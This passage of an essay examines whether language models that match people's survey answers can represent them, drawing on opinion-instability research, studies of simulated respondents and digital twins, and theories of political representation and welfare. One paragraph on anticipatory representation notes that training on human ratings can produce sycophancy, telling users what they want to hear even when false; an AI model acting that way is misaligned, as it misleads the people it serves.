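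Averaging the answers to the two wordings doesn't solve this problem, because someone has to decide which wordings to include and how much weight to give each. Adding a third version about "help for struggling families" would presumably raise the average, and the public would seem to want more spending.

The welfare case is an imperfect example, because to many Americans "welfare" means particular cash programmes, and a person could consistently want to cut those and spend more on food or housing for the poor. The result of the experiment on communist reporters is harder to explain this way, since both groups heard the same question about admitting them. The second group may well have given the better answer, because it had the principle of equal treatment in mind, but that is a claim about which circumstances bring out what people really want, and the survey can't test it.

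Even a stable and definite answer may have come from someone else. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz studied voters who were interviewed several times during a campaign and who learned between interviews where the candidates stood on an issue. He found little sign that these voters moved towards the candidate they agreed with, as they should if people choose politicians for their policies. Much more often, they kept their candidate and adopted that candidate's position. In the 2000 presidential election, for example, voters who learned that George W. Bush wanted to invest Social Security money in the stock market, and that Al Gore did not, tended to adopt the view of whichever man they already preferred.

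A voter can sensibly save time by adopting the opinions of a politician she trusts. But a model could then predict her opinions very accurately from her party alone, and its accuracy would mostly reflect what the party's leaders had been saying.

Lenz's finding doesn't cover everything people want. Zaller later wrote that his influential 1992 book on public opinion had given too much weight to survey statements that politicians induce, and too little to opinions that politicians cannot easily shape and that citizens may be unable to put into words in a survey. A model that matched every survey answer would still miss those opinions.

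### The case for stable opinions

In 1975 Christopher Achen gave the best-known reply to Converse, using the same three rounds of interviews. Suppose everyone has a fixed attitude, but each answer includes random error because people have to guess what a vague question is asking. Any two rounds would then agree to the same imperfect degree, however far apart they were. Converse had taken this same pattern as evidence that some people answer at random. Once Achen corrected for the error, attitudes looked very stable. The error was about as large for people who followed politics as for those who didn't, so Achen blamed the questions. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 article on the same interviews, also rejected the idea that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans have true attitudes.

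With three rounds of answers on a two-sided issue, the two accounts can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose everyone has a preference and gives their favoured answer about 77 per cent of the time, with half the public leaning each way. Then 65 per cent of people give the same answer in the first two rounds, and 47.5 per cent give the same answer in all three. The figures are the same for a public where 30 per cent have fixed opinions and the other 70 per cent have no preference and flip coins.

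Converse had further evidence that helps separate these explanations. He used the open-ended parts of the interviews to identify people who had brought up a particular issue themselves. Their answers to the standard question on that issue were far more stable, almost as stable as party loyalty. If the wording had been the whole problem, their answers should have been unstable too. Achen's finding and this one can both be true, because someone may follow politics in general and still have no settled view on foreign aid. Some later studies found no difference in stability between politically knowledgeable people and everyone else, while others found a modest one.

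Another way to deal with random error is to ask many questions and average the answers. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008) did this in *The Strength of Issues*, using questions in the same broad area, such as the government's role in the economy. The averages became more stable as more questions were included, until they were nearly as stable as party identification. They also predicted people's votes much better than single answers did.

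The reason is a standard piece of statistics. If each question reflects the same underlying view plus independent error, and a single answer has a correlation of r with the same person's answer in another round, then an average of k answers has a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.4, an average of ten questions reaches 0.87.

But averaging also removes what is particular to each question. The woman in our example might favour an active government across ten economic questions and still oppose this tax. A model that captured only her general lean would predict her answer wrongly. Governments have to decide on particular taxes, and a single answer is still a noisy guide to what a person wants on any one of them.

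*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026), the newest large study, finds that the noise is persistent. Jenke and King asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with a few similar questions in between. The question was usually a choice between two imaginary candidates. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 per cent of people changed their answer, although nothing had happened in the meantime and respondents apparently didn't notice the repetition. An election survey from 1948 gives a similar rate.

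Jenke and King agree with Achen that people have real preferences, but they don't think that bad questions are the main trouble. Improving the wording barely changed how often people switched. Putting the same question just before both rounds, so that the same considerations would be fresh each time, didn't help either. People who answered within about two seconds might as well have flipped a coin. With more time they switched less, but after about ten seconds the rate levelled off at 22 per cent. Jenke and King attribute much of the remainder to randomness in human thinking that no questionnaire can remove. (Few people have considerations stored up about a candidate who was invented a minute ago, so this is a weaker test of Zaller and Feldman's theory than a policy question would be.)

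In one set of experiments, researchers told people that there was a three in four chance that candidate A was better for them and the country, then asked them to vote in four races. Always choosing A gives the best odds, but 45 per cent of people did something else. Some may have been hedging on purpose. Still, someone who voted for B in one of the four races would seem to have a weak preference or none, even though the researchers had told everyone that A was more likely to be the better candidate.

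Random error is therefore a good explanation for much of the switching, which makes it hard to defend the strong version of Converse's thesis, that most people have no real views on most public issues. But random error largely cancels out in a big sample, while the welfare gap remains, so Achen's reply answers Converse much better than it answers Bartels. People do seem to have broad leanings that last for years, and firm views on the few issues they follow closely. On other issues, their answer to one wording of a question tells us rather little about what they want.

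### Scoring a model against one person

If people don't reliably repeat their own answers, it seems unfair to expect a model to reproduce all of them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) allowed for this in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. To simulate a person, the researchers gave GPT-4o the full interview transcript and told it to answer as that person.

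The simulations chose the same answer as the person 68.85 per cent of the time. The participants themselves matched their own earlier answers 81.25 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues divided one by the other:

normalised accuracy = simulation's accuracy / person's own consistency

This gives a score of 0.85 (68.85 / 81.25). A score of 1 would mean that the simulation predicted people's answers as well as the people repeated them. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71.

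In November 2026 the team published a new version that used Claude Opus 5.5 and 150 survey questions, after removing questions that closely resembled something in the interview. The last column of the table divides each average by the participants' average consistency.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by people's consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest answer | 59.3% | 0.75 |
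| Model with demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Model with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

A rule that ignores the person entirely scores 0.75, so a score of 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that rule's score and the person's own consistency a model closes. With demographics alone, Opus 5.5 closes about a twentieth of the gap, which fits the earlier finding that no model could beat a lookup by demographic group. With the interview it closes half, and with the interview and survey answers it closes two-thirds. That is a real achievement, and much better evidence about individuals than a group score.

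A model can also score higher than a person's own consistency. If someone gives the same answer to a yes-or-no question 90 per cent of the time, two of her answers will agree 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, of the time. A model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90 per cent of the time, so its normalised accuracy will be 90 divided by 82, or 1.10. The model scores higher because its prediction stays fixed, while both of her answers can vary. Opus 5.5's simulations repeated their own answers 95 to 96 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the people they simulated.

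### Digital twins

Other teams build "digital twins", simulations of particular people based on their answers to earlier questions. The main public dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), contains answers from over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions. The team's first analyses suggested that twins made from these data could predict individuals well.

A much larger test was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies on members of this panel and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers correlated with the people's at only about 0.2 on average. The team released the results in 2025 as a "mega-study" and published them in 2026 as *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*.

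The two results conflict less than they seem to, because accuracy and correlation measure different things. If 90 of 100 people say "yes" and every twin says "yes", the twins are right 90 per cent of the time without distinguishing one person from another. That accuracy does not raise the correlation across people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), another test on the Twin-2K-500 data, therefore reports accuracy separately from two kinds of correlation, one across different people's answers to the same question and one across a single person's answers to many questions. The second can be high simply because nearly everyone ranks the items in a similar order.

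Park and colleagues repeated some of Peng's tests in their 2026 version. When Opus 5.5 had only a person's demographics, its answers matched that person's 61 per cent of the time and matched the generic answers it gave with no information about anyone 75 per cent of the time. These simulations therefore resembled a generic American more than the person they were meant to simulate. When the model had the person's interview and survey answers, it matched the person 73 per cent of the time and the generic answers 64 per cent of the time.

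Richer information weakened the link between the simulated people's attitudes and their ideology, but it was still stronger than in real people. The average correlation was 0.26 for the participants, 0.57 for simulations given demographics, and 0.38 for simulations given the fullest information. Libovický had also found that small models' answers were too strongly correlated with each other.

The interviews didn't help the model predict people's choices in five economic games played for real money. In one of these, a participant decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. None of the simulations predicted people's choices clearly better than guessing the average choice for everyone, while the participants' own choices two weeks later were a noticeably better guide. A two-hour interview therefore helped the model predict people's survey answers but not their choices when real money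 was at stake.

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes the polling firm Verasight's first experiment with simulated respondents on current political questions. The older GPT-4o-mini received a description of each of 1,500 real respondents and answered in their place. It estimated Donald Trump's overall approval rating to within about four points, but it recorded about 20 per cent of the people who disapproved of him as approving. On a less familiar question about whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes, it put the wrong side in the lead and gave almost no "don't know" answers.

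A later system using GPT-5.4 came within 2.1 points on Trump's approval but missed by up to 12.8 points on other questions. Morris and colleagues found it least accurate on questions where people lacked information or hadn't settled on a view. Verasight has a reason to want this result because it sells access to human respondents. Three of Park's team founded a company that sells simulations, which gives them a reason to want the opposite result.

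The missing "don't knows" make simulated answers less accurate, and they also mean that people are assigned opinions they don't have. Someone who has never thought about zoning has no stated opinion until an interviewer presses for one. A simulated version of her that always picks a side gives her one anyway, much as Bishop's interviewers drew opinions out of people about the Public Affairs Act.

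### Copying a passing answer

A model that predicts people well has still only predicted what they said. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Joon Sung Park explains that "the participants' answers basically become our ground truth". This standard suits a survey forecast, but the resulting score doesn't measure how accurately the model captures what a person wants.

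Dividing the model's accuracy by the person's consistency makes the problem harder to see. Suppose one woman repeats 95 per cent of her answers and the model matches 85.5 per cent, while another repeats 60 per cent and the model matches 54 per cent. Both simulations score 0.9, but the first probably captures a good deal of what its subject thinks, while the second may capture little more than what its subject happened to say that day.

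The timing of the interviews could add to this. Park's participants were interviewed at the start of the first round, just before they gave the survey answers that the simulations had to predict. Suppose our woman had filled up her car that morning and complained to the interviewer about the price of petrol. The model predicts from the transcript that she opposes the carbon tax, and in the survey an hour later she does. Two weeks later, when petrol is no longer on her mind, she supports it. The normalised score is the model's accuracy divided by her consistency between rounds. Matching her first answer raises the accuracy and her change of mind lowers the consistency, so both raise the score. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Scoring the simulations against the second round of answers as well would give some idea.

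Asking a question twice also doesn't catch influences that are the same both times, such as its wording. A man who says the country spends too much on welfare may say so again two weeks later. If the survey had asked him about assistance to the poor, he might have answered "too little" both times. He would be consistent under either wording, and a model that predicted all four answers would have a perfect score. But if he then asked the model to write to his senator about the budget for helping poor families, its accurate predictions for one wording would support cutting the budget, and those for the other would support raising it.

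## What does a representative owe the people represented?

Political theorists have argued for centuries about how closely representatives should follow their constituents' stated opinions. On most of their accounts, someone could share all of those opinions and still not represent the people who hold them.

### Burke against instructions

The classic case for independence is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774). Bristol had just elected Burke and one other member to Parliament. The other member thought voters should be able to bind their representative with instructions. Burke told the voters he wouldn't accept any. He promised to give their wishes great weight and put their interest before his own, but he said he also owed them his judgment, and that a representative "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

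Burke conceded that if law-making were a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail over his. But he thought it was a matter of reason, and that voters who instructed their representative would be deciding a question before anyone had discussed it, 300 miles from the people hearing the arguments. He also thought Parliament was the assembly of "one nation, with one interest", so if Bristol wanted something that plainly harmed the rest of the country, its member should oppose it like any other member.

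Burke was describing a trustee, who acts on their own judgment of what is best, whereas a delegate does what the represented say they want. One argument for delegates is that voters have to live under the laws and pay for them, and know things about their own lives that a member of Parliament doesn't. A member's judgment also reflects their own class, friends and ambitions, so instructions protect voters from a trustee who confuses personal interests with the voters' interests. And "one interest" is hard to find when a policy such as a carbon tax leaves some households better off and others worse off.

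Whether Burke is right about the woman in the carbon-tax case seems to depend on why she opposes the tax. If cost is her only objection, a member who has read the bill and knows about the refund can judge better than she can whether the tax would hurt her, unless she has watched the debate online. If she objects to governments using prices to steer people's habits, the member knows no relevant fact that she doesn't. Overriding her would then mean putting the member's values ahead of hers, and Burke's point about hearing the arguments is a much weaker reason for doing that. In both cases, a model that repeats her "oppose" acts as a delegate would.

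Burke supported freer trade with Ireland, which many Bristol merchants feared, and legal relief for Catholics. In 1780 he gave up his campaign for re-election in Bristol when it became clear that he would lose.

### Likeness and acting for someone

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is still the usual starting point for sorting out these disputes. It distinguishes four views of what representation is, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes in detail. The last column of the table applies each view to a model whose survey answers match a group's perfectly.

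| View | What makes someone a representative | A model with a perfect survey match |
|---|---|---|
| Formalistic | The represented gave them the right to act and can hold them to account | The match provides neither |
| Descriptive | They resemble the represented | It resembles them in its survey answers |
| Symbolic | The represented accept them as standing for the group, as people accept a monarch | Only if the group accepts it |
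| Substantive | They act in the interest of the represented | The match leaves this open |

A survey match is a kind of descriptive representation. Supporters of descriptive representation want a legislature to be a portrait of the nation, with women, farmers and Catholics in the same proportions as in the population. Pitkin objected that a portrait only gives people information about its subject. It can't act for the person it depicts, for example by attending a hearing on a carbon tax, and neither can an accurate prediction of that person's survey answers.

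Matching survey answers is a narrower kind of likeness than people usually value in a politician. A legislator who has lived on a low income may notice that a yearly refund doesn't help someone who can't pay the heating bill in January, even if no pollster ever asks about it. A model can match someone's answers without having had that experience. It may still know about the problem, since people have written a great deal about being poor, but we can't tell from its survey score whether it would bring the problem up.

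Pitkin herself argued that representatives should act in the interest of the people they represent and be responsive to them. They may depart from people's wishes, as Burke wanted, but they must be able to justify it to the people concerned, and they shouldn't be persistently at odds with them without a good explanation. So a member who votes for the carbon tax owes the woman a reason. The refund is a good reason if she was worried about the cost, but if she objects on principle, the member needs a different one and may not have one.

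Suppose the woman asks a model to write her response to a public consultation, and before writing anything it tells her about the refund and asks whether that changes her mind. This comes closer to Pitkin's standard than writing "oppose" at once. But a test of survey match would give the model no credit for asking, because it scores models against her original answer.

Pitkin's standard does have a gap. It relies on the idea that people have interests which can differ from their wishes, and the Encyclopedia's entry complains that she never adequately explained how to identify them. (The next section takes up that problem.)

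### Authorisation and accountability

Authorisation means that the people represented have given someone the right to act for them. Accountability means that the representative has to answer to them for those actions. Bristol's voters authorised Burke by electing him in 1774 and held him to account in 1780, when he withdrew from the election because he expected to lose.

Knowing what people want is no substitute for either. A pollster who could correctly predict every vote in Bristol would still have no right to fill in the ballot papers. The result would be the same, but the voters would have lost the power to vote differently from the prediction and to choose somebody else next time.

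What a model lacks as a representative depends on how people use it. When the woman asks a chatbot to draft her consultation response, she authorises it to do one task. She can read the draft, change it or throw it away, which gives her more control than she has over her member of Parliament. It is harder to hold anyone accountable. The model can give reasons for what it wrote, but it loses nothing if the response harms her. The company that developed it and whoever put it into service can lose something, but she can influence them mostly as a customer.

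She has much less control if a government department asks a model what low-income women think of the tax. None of those women authorised the model to answer for them. Most will never learn that it did, and they can't dismiss it. Under Andrew Rehfeld's 2006 general theory of representation, someone becomes a representative when the relevant audience accepts them as one, even if the process is undemocratic. If the department accepted simulated women in place of real ones, the simulation could, by extension, count as the real women's representative.

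Authorisation and accountability aren't enough either. The Encyclopedia points out that the formalistic view, which defines representation by these two conditions, has no standard for how well a representative behaves. A legislator who wins every election but never reads a bill meets both conditions. Similarly, a user can give an assistant full permission to act and still get poor service.

### Beyond delegates and trustees

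Many theorists now think "delegate or trustee?" is several questions in one. Rehfeld argued in 2009 that it combines three separate choices, summarised by Blumenau, Wolkenstein and Wratil in *Citizens' Preferences for Multidimensional Representation*. Representatives can seek the good of a particular group or of society as a whole. They can rely on their own judgment or on someone else's, such as their constituents'. They can also be more or less sensitive to sanctions, above all the threat of losing the next election.

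Three choices with two options each give eight possible types. Burke's trustee seeks the good of the whole, uses his own judgment and ignores the threat of losing office. The usual delegate does the opposite on all three. The other six are just as possible. A politician might vote for a carbon tax because she thinks it is good for the country and also expects it to be popular by the next election. Another might have a safe seat and still vote exactly as her constituents ask, because she thinks she should.

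A survey match concerns only part of the second choice. A model that predicts the woman's "oppose" has an accurate record of her judgment, but it may not rely on that record when it advises her. The match also doesn't show whose good the advice would promote. As for sanctions, developers do retrain models whose answers they dislike. This works somewhat like the threat of losing an election, except that the developer, rather than the woman, decides.

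Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, classifies representation differently, by how representatives and voters are connected. In promissory representation, politicians make campaign promises and voters check whether the politicians kept them. Developers do something similar when they publish rules for how a model should behave. But those are a company's promises to its users, and people who only appear in a simulation may not be users.

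In anticipatory representation, politicians do what they expect voters to reward at the next election. This resembles training on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. But a politician who votes for the carbon tax can hope that the woman will have received a refund or two before she next votes, while a rater usually judges an answer soon after reading it, before anyone has lived with its results. This makes it easier for training to produce sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them.

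Gyroscopic representatives act on their own experience and principles. Surrogate representatives act for people outside their district, as when one legislator speaks for gay people across a whole country. Most of those people can't vote the legislator out, but voters in the legislator's own district can. A model that stands in for low-income women would be an extreme kind of surrogate, because it has no voters at all.

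Mansbridge considers all four forms legitimate, although only the promissory one meets the traditional standard of accountability. She wants people to judge the other three by how well the whole system of representation works, including how well it supports deliberation. That standard helps justify representation by politicians, who work among rivals, journalists and constituents, but it helps justify representation by a model only if the people represented have similar ways to challenge it.

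The gyroscopic form of representation offers the best defence of survey match. If voters can find someone who already thinks as they do, they needn't supervise that person closely. Mansbridge (2011), in *Clarifying the Concept of Representation*, proposes a "selection model" along these lines to replace the idea of the trustee. Some evidence suggests that politics works this way. Matsusaka (2024) found that legislators voted mostly according to their own ideology, and that constituents' opinions were of secondary importance. Neither competitive elections nor term limits were reliably associated with how well legislators matched their voters. The results fit theories in which voters choose like-minded people much better than theories in which politicians obey voters for fear of defeat.

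Choosing a representative by the views voters can see works only if those views also drive the representative's conduct. In the open models described earlier, questionnaire answers were only weakly related to the replies the models were likely to give, so a survey match is weak grounds for choosing a model. This objection will weaken if later models' answers and conduct match more closely.

### Who shapes the interests?

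All of these accounts can make it sound as if people's interests already exist and a representative only has to find them. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, objects that the ideas of the delegate and the trustee both depend on this assumption. Politicians also portray their constituents, telling them who they are and what they need, and present themselves as the right person to represent them. The portrayal is always selective, and constituents may reject it. In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration, and a large part of the public didn't respond as he had hoped.

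Saward breaks a claim to represent people into five parts. A maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, which is a picture of the actual people, the referent. Suppose a company tells a government department that its model speaks for low-income women, who oppose green taxes. The company is the maker, the department is the audience and the model is the subject. The object is "low-income women who oppose green taxes", and the referent is the women themselves. The company might have drawn a different and equally accurate picture from the women's answers, such as "women who want lower bills". The department would then probably have reached a different conclusion about a green tax with a refund.

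When a politician makes a claim of this kind, constituents can reject it. Saward imagines one of them asking, "who are you to tell me what I want?" But the women in the company's claim aren't its audience, so they can't object to a description they never see, and the department may see less need to ask them anything once it has the model. According to Blumenau and colleagues, many theorists who share Saward's approach think a claim to represent people is legitimate only if those people accept it. A survey match can't show acceptance, because people can give the same answer as a model without agreeing that it should speak for them.

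Saward allows that some things are simply facts, and the $600 refund is one, so it doesn't follow that interests are whatever representatives make of them. People can still dispute whether money is the most important thing about the tax for this woman.

Lisa Disch extends the point to research on public opinion. As the last section described, the wording of a question can change people's answers, which led Larry Bartels to doubt that there are definite preferences for a government to follow. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, Disch (2011) blames this difficulty on scholars' expectation that preferences exist before politics and that representatives respond to them, rather than on a defect of mass democracy. She argues that representatives help form preferences and can do so legitimately. She judges legitimacy by reflexivity, which is roughly how far a political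 system prompts people to question and contest what others say on their behalf.

Disch's account may be too forgiving. A politician who talks voters into a position and then follows it would agree with them perfectly, and Gabriel Lenz found that voters often do adopt the positions of politicians they already like. Disch can reply that reflexivity is meant to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, but reflexivity describes a whole political system and is much harder to measure than agreement. Agreement alone doesn't show whether the politician or the voters changed position. Similarly, if enough people ask a chatbot about the carbon tax before a pollster calls, a good match between its answers and theirs may partly reflect its influence on them.

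### Scoring politicians by agreement

Political scientists were scoring politicians against their voters long before anyone scored language models. In *Measuring Representation* (1978), Christopher Achen, whose reply to Converse was described earlier, proposed three measures. Proximity is the average distance between a representative's position and each constituent's. Centrism is the distance between the representative's position and the constituents' average position. Responsiveness is how much representatives' positions change from district to district as the voters' average opinion changes.

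With squared distances, the first two measures are related by

average squared distance = (r − m)² + V

where r is the representative's position, m is the average position of the constituents and V is their variance, or how spread out they are. Suppose three voters place themselves at 2, 4 and 9 on a ten-point scale of support for the carbon tax. Their average is 5 and the variance is about 8.7. A representative at 5 has an average squared distance of 8.7 from them, and one at 6 has 9.7. Nobody can do better than 8.7, because the voters disagree with each other. A poor proximity score may therefore reflect a divided district and not a bad representative.

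Representatives can be responsive to voters' opinions without agreeing with them. Suppose three districts have average opinions of 3, 5 and 7, and their representatives hold positions of 6, 8 and 10. From each district to the next, the voters' average and the representative's position both rise by 2, so responsiveness is perfect, yet every representative is 3 points from their district. Matsusaka (2025) tested whether this matters in practice and concluded that responsiveness is an unreliable guide to agreement with voters. District-level opinion data on particular laws are rare, so Matsusaka (2024) used laws that opponents later challenged in a referendum, where legislators and their constituents had voted on the same text.

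Another way to get around the lack of data is to give every voter and politician a single score from left to right, based on their positions on many issues, and compare the scores. David Broockman (2015) argues in *Public Opinion and Political Representation* that this is badly misleading. He imagines a voter who thinks that schools shouldn't employ gay teachers and that the country should have open borders. One view is far to the right and the other far to the left, so the voter's score is in the middle and a researcher would call this person a moderate. A politician who takes a middle-of-the-road position on both issues would also score in the middle, but the voter would find the politician much too liberal on gay teachers and much too restrictive on immigration.

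The same arithmetic makes some politicians look extreme. If a politician takes a mildly conservative position on every issue, a scale built from yes-or-no answers counts every answer as conservative and places that person at its far end. Broockman concludes in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* that these scores measure how consistently someone takes one side.

Broockman asked Americans to choose among seven concrete policies, from far left to far right, on each of 12 issues. On a typical issue, about 45 per cent chose a policy more extreme than either party's usual position, and 18 per cent chose the moderate one. Yet most people's average across the issues was close to the middle. People who scored near the middle of a standard left–right scale were no less likely to support extreme policies than people at its ends.

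These odd mixtures seem to reflect views on particular issues that people's ideology doesn't predict, although the views are far from fixed. Broockman asked 515 of the respondents the same questions again two months later. A person's two answers on the same issue correlated at 0.56 on average, while answers on different issues correlated at 0.13. If people had only a general ideology plus random error, the two figures would be about the same. Even if all the instability on single issues were error, correcting for it would only raise 0.13 to about 0.23.

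### The delegate paradox

In *The Delegate Paradox*, Ahler and Broockman show how far the two kinds of score can diverge. Their example uses five constituents of Adam Schiff, a Democratic member of Congress, and five bills from 2009. Each constituent supported the liberal side on three or four of the bills. A majority supported the liberal side on every bill, but different people made up that majority each time. Schiff voted for the liberal side all five times.

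| | Share of positions that are liberal | Agreement with constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Average constituent | 72% | – |
| Schiff | 100% | 18 of 25 answers |
| A moderate who opposes the stimulus bill | 80% | 17 of 25 answers |

The moderate is closer to the average constituent in ideology but agrees with the constituents less. (Ahler and Broockman give the moderate an agreement score of 0.64, but the answers they list come to 17 out of 25, or 0.68.) A delegate who follows the majority on every bill will therefore look more extreme than their constituents. Using six years of survey data, Ahler and Broockman found that a House of Representatives made up of such delegates would still look polarised. The real members looked even more polarised, especially the Republicans. Democrats voted with their district's majority 69 per cent of the time and Republicans 52 per cent, barely above the 50 per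 cent expected by chance.

Voters also seem to care more about issues than about ideology. In an experiment by Ahler and Broockman, 132 people chose between two invented politicians with positions on four issues. One agreed with everything the person had said in a survey two months earlier. The other was closer to the person on the left–right scale but disagreed on all four issues. Two-thirds chose the politician who agreed with them on the issues. The result was much the same when the researchers showed people where both politicians stood on the scale.

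*What Would Delegates Do?* finds that delegates look much more extreme than the median voter in constituencies that lean left or right, but not in evenly divided ones. The paradox therefore can't explain why politicians from closely fought districts are so far from their voters.

Following the majority on every issue can also leave most people unhappy, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe showed in 1976. For example, five voters might face three proposals. Two of the voters support all three, and each of the others supports only one, a different one in each case. Every proposal then has three votes out of five. A representative who backs all three proposals follows the majority each time, yet three of the five voters disagree with two of the three decisions.

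For language models, Broockman's criticism applies most directly to tests like the Political Compass, which reduce a model's answers to a point on a map. A model in the centre of the map may share few opinions with a person in the centre. OpinionQA avoids this problem by comparing answers to each question before averaging. But it weights every question equally, and so does Ahler and Broockman's measure of agreement, as they acknowledge. If the woman cares a great deal about her heating bill and very little about most of the other questions, a model could fail to match her answer on heating and still get a high score.

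### Matching voters to parties

Millions of people already use voting advice applications, software that matches them with a representative based on their opinions. Before an election in Germany, for example, a website called the Wahl-O-Mat shows users 38 political statements. Users agree, disagree or stay neutral, and can mark some statements as especially important. The site then ranks the parties by how closely their answers match the user's.

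In 2014, Thomas Fossen and Joel Anderson criticised the idea behind voting advice applications, which compare users' survey answers with the positions of parties or candidates. They argued that this matching makes sense if citizens already have preferences and an election adds them up, but that other conceptions of democracy would call for different tools. If democracy depends on people reasoning together, a tool should help users examine their preferences before it uses them to find a match. If it depends on people challenging those in power, a tool should help users question which statements the survey includes and who chose them.

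Suppose the woman reads "The government should introduce a carbon tax" and clicks "disagree". The site takes her answer as given and ranks parties that oppose the tax higher for her. One of those parties may also want to abolish the refund. A tool of the second kind would tell her about the refund and ask again. One of the third kind might ask why the survey has a statement about taxing fuel and none about the price of train tickets.

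Designers of matching tools can fairly reply that many voters don't know where the parties stand, and that telling them is useful and relatively neutral. If a tool also tries to improve people's preferences, someone has to decide which facts and arguments to include, and that person may have a favourite party. A bad match also does limited harm, because the user still has to vote. She can ignore the ranking, and whichever party wins gets its authority from the voters and will face them again. A model that goes straight from her answers to a decision leaves out the vote.

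### What citizens say they want

Asking people how they want to be represented might settle some of this. Most studies before 2021 found that voters prefer delegates to trustees. But people can take a question about a politician who follows their own judgment to mean one who ignores voters, so it is hard to know which they were rejecting. In 2021, Blumenau and colleagues tried to separate the two by surveying just over 2,000 people in each of Germany, Britain and the United States.

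Between 87 and 90 per cent of people in each country wanted a representative who would advance their policy preferences, but most did not want one who resembled them personally. Between 71 and 83 per cent preferred representatives who weren't swayed by the threat of losing an election.

The researchers then had people choose which of two invented politicians would represent them better. A politician who shared the person's view on a single policy was 13 to 20 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Belonging to the person's party added 11 to 15 points, and independence from the party line added about 8 to 11. Sharing two traits, such as gender and social class, added at most about 5 points on average, though it mattered more to ethnic minorities and people from migrant families. Sensitivity to elections made no difference.

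These results give some support to survey match, since agreement on policy mattered most to people and personal likeness mattered much less. They are weaker evidence that people would accept representation without accountability. Answers to the questions about elections weren't very consistent with each other, so people may not have had clear views on the subject. Also, all the politicians they compared held elected office, and someone can like a politician who ignores the threat of defeat while still wanting the power to vote them out.

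The surveys also can't show whether people want a representative to follow their opinions or their interests. Blumenau and colleagues deliberately avoided assuming that people have objective interests. They measured the wish for substantive representation by averaging people's answers to four statements. One described a representative who would "promote the policy views that I hold", and another described one who would "promote policies that would benefit me, even on issues I am unfamiliar with". The woman in the carbon-tax case could agree strongly with both statements, but if cost is her only objection, the first representative would vote against the tax and the second would vote for it.

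## What is a person's interest, if it is not what they say they want?

A representative can promote what benefits the woman only if there is some fact about what benefits her. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, sorts theories of welfare into three kinds. According to mental-state theories, people are well off to the extent that they have experiences such as pleasure. According to preference theories, they are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. According to objective-list theories, things like health, education and friendship are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

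Preference theories look the most promising for learning people's interests by asking them questions. The economist John Harsanyi defended one in 1982 on the principle of "preference autonomy", which makes a person's own wants the final test of what is good for that person. He thought pleasure was too narrow a test, because someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants to please the friend, and the giver's own pleasure is secondary. He also saw no way to prove that people ought to want the states of mind a philosopher considers worthy if they don't want them.

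### Two problems with getting what you want

On the simplest preference theory, a person's interest is whatever they prefer at the moment. But people's preferences often rest on false beliefs. A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by the contributor crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. Getting the drink would satisfy that person's preference but harm them.

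Defenders of the simple theory can reply that the drinker also has a much stronger preference for staying alive, which the bleach would frustrate. Adding up all of someone's preferences then gives the right answer. This works when the person already has the stronger preference, but people whose circumstances have lowered all their expectations may not have it.

Jon Elster named this second problem after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In his 1982 essay *Sour grapes*, he calls such preferences adaptive, because people have adjusted what they want to what they can get. If only preferences count, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his dislike is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

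Amartya Sen found a similar pattern in a health survey. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, researchers asked people in Singur, near Calcutta, how healthy they were. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3 per cent of the widows did. Widows in India were an especially deprived group, so they had probably come to regard poor health as normal. A language model that matched their survey answers would describe them as healthy.

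Martha Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with a husband who abused her. According to Nussbaum, Vasanti found the abuse painful and bad, but she thought it was part of a woman's lot and didn't think it violated her rights. She eventually left, and later helped other battered women report their cases to the police.

A preference can change with circumstances without being suspect. Elster separates adaptation from learning, using Sen's example of a farm labourer who doesn't want to move to the city. Suppose the labourer moves anyway and comes to prefer city life. He may have learned what it is like, or he may have resigned himself to it. Elster suggests testing this by sending him back to the country. If he learned something, he should still prefer the city, whereas if he merely adapted, he will probably adapt again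 and prefer the country. The test isn't perfect, since addictions can also outlast the circumstances that caused them.

Some adaptation also seems healthy. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to care more about music has changed her preferences to suit what is possible. She may know why they changed and be glad they did, whereas Vasanti, looking back, was not glad of what she had once accepted.

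### Four ways to correct a preference

Most preference theorists respond to these problems by asking what people would want under better conditions. A person's reflective preference is what they would want, and endorse wanting, after thinking it through with the relevant facts. Theorists define these conditions in different ways.

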